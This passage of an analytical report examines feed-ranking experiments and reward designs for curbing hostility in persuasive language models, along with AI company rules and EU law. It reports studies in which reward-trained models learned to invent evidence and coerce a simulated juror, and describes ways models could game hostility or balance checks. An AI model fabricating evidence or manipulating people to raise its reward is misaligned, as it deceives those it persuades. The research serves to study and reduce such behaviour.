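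The differences between the algorithms are too small to show which works best. The effect may also depend on the platform. Among participants who had not used X before the experiment, the estimated reduction was 0.015 standard deviations and indistinguishable from zero.

The algorithms slightly increased general trust in other people but had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was also one of the two algorithms that clearly reduced polarization. Downranking toxic posts did not detectably worsen participants' experiences.

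Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants completed the last survey, although completion rates did not differ detectably between the groups. The extension did not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. A platform that changed everyone's feed on every device might therefore have a larger effect.

### Two kinds of bridging

The word "bridging" covers two different signals in this experiment. The Uprank algorithms did not measure approval from anyone. They used Google software that rates the wording of a post, and the version that also penalized hostility calculated

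score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The bridging term averages six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined rating for scapegoating, outrage and alienation. Toxicity covers insults, threats and attacks on identity. The "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky similarly used software to favour constructive wording.

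This rule treats minority grievances differently from a rule based on approval. The interpreter post tells a personal story, so it might score 0.45 even if few people in either party care about it. If its author adds "The board doesn't care about people like us", the persuasion rating might rise to 0.3 and toxicity to 0.2, which cuts the score to 0.20. The rule therefore ranks calm complaints above angry ones about the same mistreatment.

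Diverse Approval came closer to bridging in the usual sense, but it used simulated approval. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. Posts needed at least 3 from both, and the algorithm favoured those whose lower score was highest. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check these ratings against real partisans' opinions, so the weak result is limited evidence against ranking by real approval from both parties.

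### Revenue and adaptation by authors

Platforms earn advertising money from users' attention, so they could lose revenue if a healthier feed led people to use them less. Stray and colleagues report that their algorithms reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.20, but increased use of X by 0.32. They conclude that reducing polarization need not conflict with a platform's business.

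The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The paper presents those figures as averages for all five algorithms, but they almost exactly match its separate results for the two Uprank algorithms. A simple average of the five estimates for X is an increase of only 0.13 minutes, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about a sixth. Stafford also points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that use fell on two of the three platforms. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that its users welcomed a break, but the researchers say they don't know why X differed.

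The losses were small, however. In the figures Stray and colleagues report, the combined change across the three platforms was about 11 seconds a day, or 2%, and was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Time spent is also an imperfect guide to revenue, and the experiment did not measure advertising income or whether users would stay for years. Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary if platforms refuse to give up engagement ranking.

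People who write posts would also adapt to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect this to help, because politicians and journalists who want an audience would write more constructively. But they might learn only to sound constructive. The person who wrote the attack could instead write, "I respect my Red neighbours, and it breaks my heart that their party wants us to die." Software that rewards respect and compassion might promote this version even though the accusation is the same.

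Approval from real opponents is harder to fake, because Reds would probably still reject the post. Authors could respond by avoiding every subject the parties disagree on, which would make the feed calmer but less useful. Like the earlier feed experiments, this one changed too few people's feeds to show how authors would adapt.

Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people choose such feeds on Bluesky and related apps, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. If enough people adopt the feeds, researchers will be able to observe how people who write posts respond. But the users will have chosen these feeds, so their reactions may not predict those of people whose platform changes the ranking for everyone.

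## Rewards, penalties and rules for persuasive language models

Developers can change the reward used to train a persuasive language model, just as a platform can change its ranking signal. Researchers have used penalties to make such models less deceptive and coercive, with partial success. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a penalty for hostility to an out-group in these models. Company rules and laws also limit political uses of AI, but they mostly restrict messages and targeting rather than what the models are rewarded for.

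### Penalties for deception and coercion

Wei and colleagues found that models trained as prosecutors learned to invent evidence and coerce a simulated juror, and then tested several remedies. The simplest was to add instructions that defined each persuasion strategy and forbade the misaligned ones. Before reward training, these instructions reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

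Some models also learned first from arguments with no misaligned strategies. The researchers collected 614 of these from the models themselves and 614 from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. Imitating GPT-5.4-mini reduced misaligned strategies by 45.1% in the smaller model and 16.4% in the larger one.

Once the researchers rewarded the models for belief shift alone, the models quickly returned to forbidden strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better behaved. Sometimes a model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. The texting bots that American campaigns used in 2026 also rely on instructions, which might become less effective in the same way if a company trained its bot on replies or votes.

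A penalty in the reward itself lasted better. The researchers used

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f − 0.3 × Σ x_k

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt and μ₃ is the belief after the third argument, so μ₃ − μ₀ is the belief shift. The term r_f is a score for correct formatting. For each misaligned strategy k, x_k is 1 if a judge model found it in the prosecutor's arguments and 0 otherwise. Each strategy found lowers the reward by as much as a 30-percentage-point increase in belief would raise it.

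Suppose, leaving formatting aside, that an honest argument moves the juror from 10% to 60% and earns 0.50. An argument that moves the juror to 96% by inventing evidence, distorting evidence and dictating the verdict earns 0.86 − 0.90, or −0.04. But an argument that reaches 96% only by inventing evidence earns 0.56, more than the honest argument. Inventing six pieces of evidence also brings the same penalty as inventing one, because x_k records only whether the strategy appeared.

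After 200 training steps with the penalty, misaligned strategies fell by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one. For models that had first imitated GPT-5.4-mini, the drops were 72.1% and 60.5%. Coercion fell more than distortion, possibly because a model can remove a threat by changing a phrase but must check every claim against the evidence to avoid fabrication.

Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognize fabrications by having them judge real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one altered detail, and the models' own fabrications. The models became almost perfect at spotting their own fabrications, but they used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before.

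The results were similar when a DeepSeek model replaced Qwen as the juror, although the shared judge and auditor may still have missed some misconduct.

### What restraint costs

The penalty limited how persuasive the models became. Training on belief shift alone increased the juror's average belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. With the penalty, the increases were 27.3% and 26.0%, or 31.0% and 48.5% for models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison is rough because the penalized models also had the list of strategies in their instructions. Still, a campaign that cared only about winning would have a reason to drop the penalty.

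Restraint may reduce the reward even more when systems are rewarded for attention. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) describes an experiment that generated rewrites of political text and selected those with the highest predicted attention on X, Bluesky and Mastodon. Selection raised the predicted reward by 0.087 to 0.098 when the rewrites had to stay strictly factual, and by 0.396 to 0.591 when they could depart further from the original. The gain was therefore roughly four-fifths smaller under the strict rule.

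The looser rewrites were less civil, especially on X and Bluesky, and some named an adversary or turned an administrative issue into a moral conflict. They also added a personal voice, which need not be hostile, so banning only hostility might reduce the gains much less than requiring strict factuality did. The gains were a model's predictions, not measured reactions from real readers.

### Penalizing hostility to an out-group

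A developer could adapt Wei and colleagues' reward to division in several ways. These are proposals, and the numbers in the examples are invented. Suppose a model writes four messages for the hospital candidate, and a classifier scores each one's hostility from 0 to 1:

| Message | Approval in the candidate's party | Approval in the other party | Hostility score | Criticized group's members who call it unfair |
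|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: "Our hospital saves lives. I'll vote to keep it open." | 70% | 42% | 0 | No group criticized |
| Record: "The other party cut the hospital's budget three times, and then the emergency room closed." | 74% | 20% | 0.3 | 30% |
| Open attack: "The other party doesn't care if you die." | 76% | 3% | 1 | 90% |
| Coded attack: "Our hospital should be for people who share our values." | 75% | 44% | 0.1 | 80% (newcomers to the county) |

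A reward for approval in the candidate's own party favours the open attack. The most direct change is to subtract a penalty for hostility:

r = s − λh

where s is the success score, h is the hostility score and λ is the size of the penalty. With λ = 20, the open attack falls to 56 and the policy message stays at 70. But the coded attack wins with 73, because the classifier hardly notices it. The accurate criticism of the other party's record drops to 68, below the policy message.

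The covariance condition indicates how large the penalty must be. If h is simply 1 for hostile messages and 0 for others, light tuning changes the hostile share p at the rate

Cov(h, s − λh) = p(1 − p) × (g − λ)

where g is the average advantage of hostile messages in the success score. If hostile drafts win 1.25 more votes than others, the penalty must exceed 1.25 votes to make them rarer. Classifier errors raise this threshold. If the classifier catches a share d of hostile messages and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the penalty must exceed g/(d − f). With d = 0.8 and f = 0.2, that is about 2.1 votes.

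Developers might instead try to remove hostile examples from the data that trains their reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a related attempt, with a reward model trained to predict when users would give a chatbot's reply a "Love" reaction. The researchers filtered out unsafe examples with a simple classifier, but this only marginally reduced the reward model's bias against safety. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which is closer to adding a penalty than to cleaning the data.

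### Rewarding approval from both sides

A reward based on the lower of the two parties' approval ratings needs no hostility classifier. Under this reward, the open attack scores 3 and the policy message scores 42. The message about the other party's record scores only 20, although it is accurate. The coded attack scores highest, at 44, because neither party's approval reflects how newcomers feel.

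In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether opposing sides can approve of the same AI answer. They took 200 questions on 20 disputed issues from Reddit posts, collected answers from five AI models, and had 7,434 Americans rate the answers. Some answers argued for one side, and "balanced" ones gave each side a short paragraph. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

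| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A reward for conservatives' approval would favour the conservative answer, while a reward for the lower of the two sides' approval scores would favour the balanced one. Each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took its side. Equal approval isn't enough, since both sides liked Grok's default answers less than the balanced ones. Stray and colleagues therefore first find the answers for which neither side's approval could rise without the other's falling, then choose the one with the smallest gap in approval.

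Some issues were more difficult than the averages suggest. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26% of conservatives' approval, and on cutting police funding it lost 14% of liberals'. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers. People were also rating answers to questions, whereas a campaign message is supposed to favour a candidate. Nobody trained a model on the ratings.

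Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training a model on approval from people with different viewpoints. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, then estimate the note's Community Notes helpfulness score, which discounts approval that comes from shared views, and use that estimate as the reward. They warned that a model might learn to write notes that seemed neutral and well sourced but were wrong. It might also settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they suggested an extra reward for novelty.

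X has since deployed a related system. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an AI writer that uses two versions of Grok, one trained on data about which notes people found helpful. Other models discard weak drafts and withdraw notes that get poor early ratings. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that won enough agreement to appear publicly.

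People who usually disagree can therefore agree on AI-written text in large numbers. But the results combine the effects of training, filtering and deletion, so they don't show how much training contributed. The notes also add context to misleading posts rather than promote candidates, and the study did not measure hostility.

A field test of a different AI writer is compatible with the worry about blandness. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), AI notes reached "helpful" status less often than human notes (13.1% versus 18.0%), but they also reached "not helpful" status less often (1.1% versus 4.1%). Inoffensive writing could produce this pattern, but so could timing, since the AI notes appeared later and collected fewer ratings, and the scoring system penalizes notes with few ratings.

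Rewarding the appearance of balance is riskier than rewarding real approval from both sides. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined what earned reward from simulated users who preferred answers that matched their ideology. On political questions, answers that contrasted two views scored higher, but many of them mentioned the opposing belief only to explain why the user's own belief was right. A classifier that counts "on the other hand" as evidence of fairness would rate such answers as fair.

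### Counting the criticized group's response

To protect newcomers in the hospital example, developers could ask them. The reward would be

r = s − w × (percentage of the criticized group who call the message unfair)

With a weight w of 0.1, the open and coded attacks both score 67, the policy message 70 and the accurate criticism 71. This is the only one of these rewards that gives the accurate criticism the highest score. If w rises to 0.2, the criticism falls to 68 and the policy message scores highest, so the weight determines whether the model learns to criticize.

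Asking people whether a message "describes your group fairly" separates contempt from damaging facts better than asking whether they like it. Members of a governing party may dislike being reminded of a budget cut, for example, but many would concede that it happened. People could still call every criticism unfair once they knew that their answers affected the reward. This would give powerful groups, such as lobbyists and party leaders, a veto and the same protection as a vulnerable minority.

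Someone must also identify the criticized group. A coded message may not name the group, and a developer who does not recognize the code will not know which group to consult. A small group may also have too few members to rate thousands of drafts. Simulated members would be cheaper, but they would have the same problems as simulated voters.

### Capping hostility at the untuned level

A developer may be willing to accept the hostility a model already produces but not an increase. Instead of a fixed penalty, the developer can adjust it after each round of training:

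new λ = max(0, λ + η × (H − H₀))

Here H₀ is the share of hostile messages before tuning, H is the current share and η sets how fast the penalty adjusts. Suppose 20% of messages are hostile at first and 27% are hostile after one round. With η = 100, the penalty rises by 7 points of approval per hostile message. If the share later falls below 20%, the penalty shrinks, and it disappears if voters themselves punish hostility.

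This design targets the increase in hostility that tuning causes, and developers do not have to guess the right penalty. However, it accepts the untuned model's level of hostility, however high that is. A cap on the share of hostile messages also would not prevent those messages from becoming more vicious or more concentrated on certain recipients. If strong partisans are 10% of the audience, a model could send hostile messages to all of them and to one in nine of everyone else, and the overall share would still be 20%. Developers would need a separate cap for each kind of recipient to prevent this concentration.

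### Who decides what counts as divisive

Any of these designs could suppress legitimate political speech, and could affect some parties more than others. *Polistemics* (2026) evaluated how language models convey political information and found that they tend to flatten distinctive rhetoric into a neutral style. In Germany, the Social Democrats lost least because their language was already close to that style. The far-right AfD lost the most, and its results improved more than any other party's when the researchers removed party labels. A hostility penalty did not cause this flattening, but one based on a model's estimate of normal language could put the same parties at a disadvantage.

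Training can make a model's treatment of the two sides more even. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompts about politically opposed subjects. To train for even-handed language, they used

reward = (score for balanced framing) × (score for helpfulness)

The framing score was highest for answers midway between sample left-wing and right-wing answers. Multiplying the scores meant that a broken or useless answer earned nothing, however neutral it was. Without the helpfulness score, the model could have appeared balanced by hedging or refusing. Rewarding helpfulness alone would have encouraged it to adopt whatever slant each prompt invited.

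The training raised the model's even-handed framing score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. A Gemini model judged the answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the final results, so the improvement did not depend on one model's errors in judging.

The trial by Phan and colleagues is the closest published test of a reward against division, but it measures a different property. They define bias as inconsistency, so a model that insulted both parties equally could count as unbiased. Their method is more useful for checking a hostility penalty. Developers could swap the parties' names in a message and require the hostility classifier to give both versions the same score.

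Developers could also penalize only messages that labellers from both parties consider hostile. That would protect criticism that one party finds outrageous and the other finds fair, but it would again miss attacks on newcomers that both parties accept. No formula can settle disputes over which messages are hostile, but developers can publish the codebook, report which messages the penalty affects and let the criticized groups object.

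### AI companies' rules

Outside limits differ in what they restrict and whom they apply to. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, retrain and run without the developer's involvement.

| Limit | What it restricts | Effect on a campaign running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on election fine-tuning | Training data about elections, whatever the success signal | None |
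| OpenAI's campaign rules | Messages and targeting | None |
| EU political advertising regulation | Personal data and targeting; it also requires labels | Applies to the campaign's advertising in the EU |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms' use of data to target advertisements and, indirectly, their ranking signals | Only through the platforms it uses |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini because the data concerned elections. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement on social media. The block depends on the subject rather than the reward, so it would presumably also stop someone from training a model to write more civil campaign messages. It did not prevent their main experiment, which used open-weight Qwen and Llama models.

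OpenAI also prohibits candidates from using its tools to generate advertisements. According to The Washington Post's analysis, excerpted by Slashdot, two congressional candidates said in official filings that they had used their subscriptions for advertising. In the summer of 2026, the newspaper asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers for a female veteran running for office. ChatGPT wrote several, apparently against the rules, but refused the same request weeks later. It also wrote an email seeking donations to a particular candidate, then refused to do so later the same day.

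Because of this inconsistency, the rules do little to restrain even campaigns that use ChatGPT. They also don't distinguish hostile advertisements from civil ones. Eric Wilson, the Republican strategist, complained that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop a policy on early education but not to write a post promoting it. Anthropic adopted narrower rules in September 2025, allowing more political content but still forbidding deception and voter targeting.

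State laws can apply to campaigns regardless of which model they use. More than 30 American states limit deepfakes in campaigns, according to the same analysis, but those laws cover fabricated images, audio and video. A hostile text message from a model trained on votes would not normally violate them.

### European law

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, governs data and targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if they collected it directly from the person and the person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions, religion and ethnicity. Advertisements must carry labels and say who paid for them and whether they were targeted.

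These rules apply to a campaign whether it uses ChatGPT or an open-weight model. In Europe, the hospital candidate could not buy a list of likely supporters and send each one a different online advertisement based on their inferred politics. But the candidate could train a model on simulated voters, which requires no real person's data, and show everyone the most hostile result, properly labelled. The regulation does not restrict the success signal used to train the model or how hostile the message can be.

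It has also changed where campaigns advertise. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, citing the new requirements. Parties that want to reach voters on those companies' platforms must now rely more on ordinary posts, whose audience depends on the platform's ranking.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling based on sensitive data. It also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, including risks from their recommendation systems. A regulator could therefore ask such a platform to change a ranking signal that promoted hostility. The Act imposes no such duty on a campaign that trains its own model, but a feed that promoted less hostility would give the campaign less reason to train its model to be hostile.

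Large platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Such a feed could still use engagement to rank posts, based on their popularity with everyone. Ranking by general popularity promoted toxic posts in the Bluesky experiment, so a feed without profiling could still be hostile.
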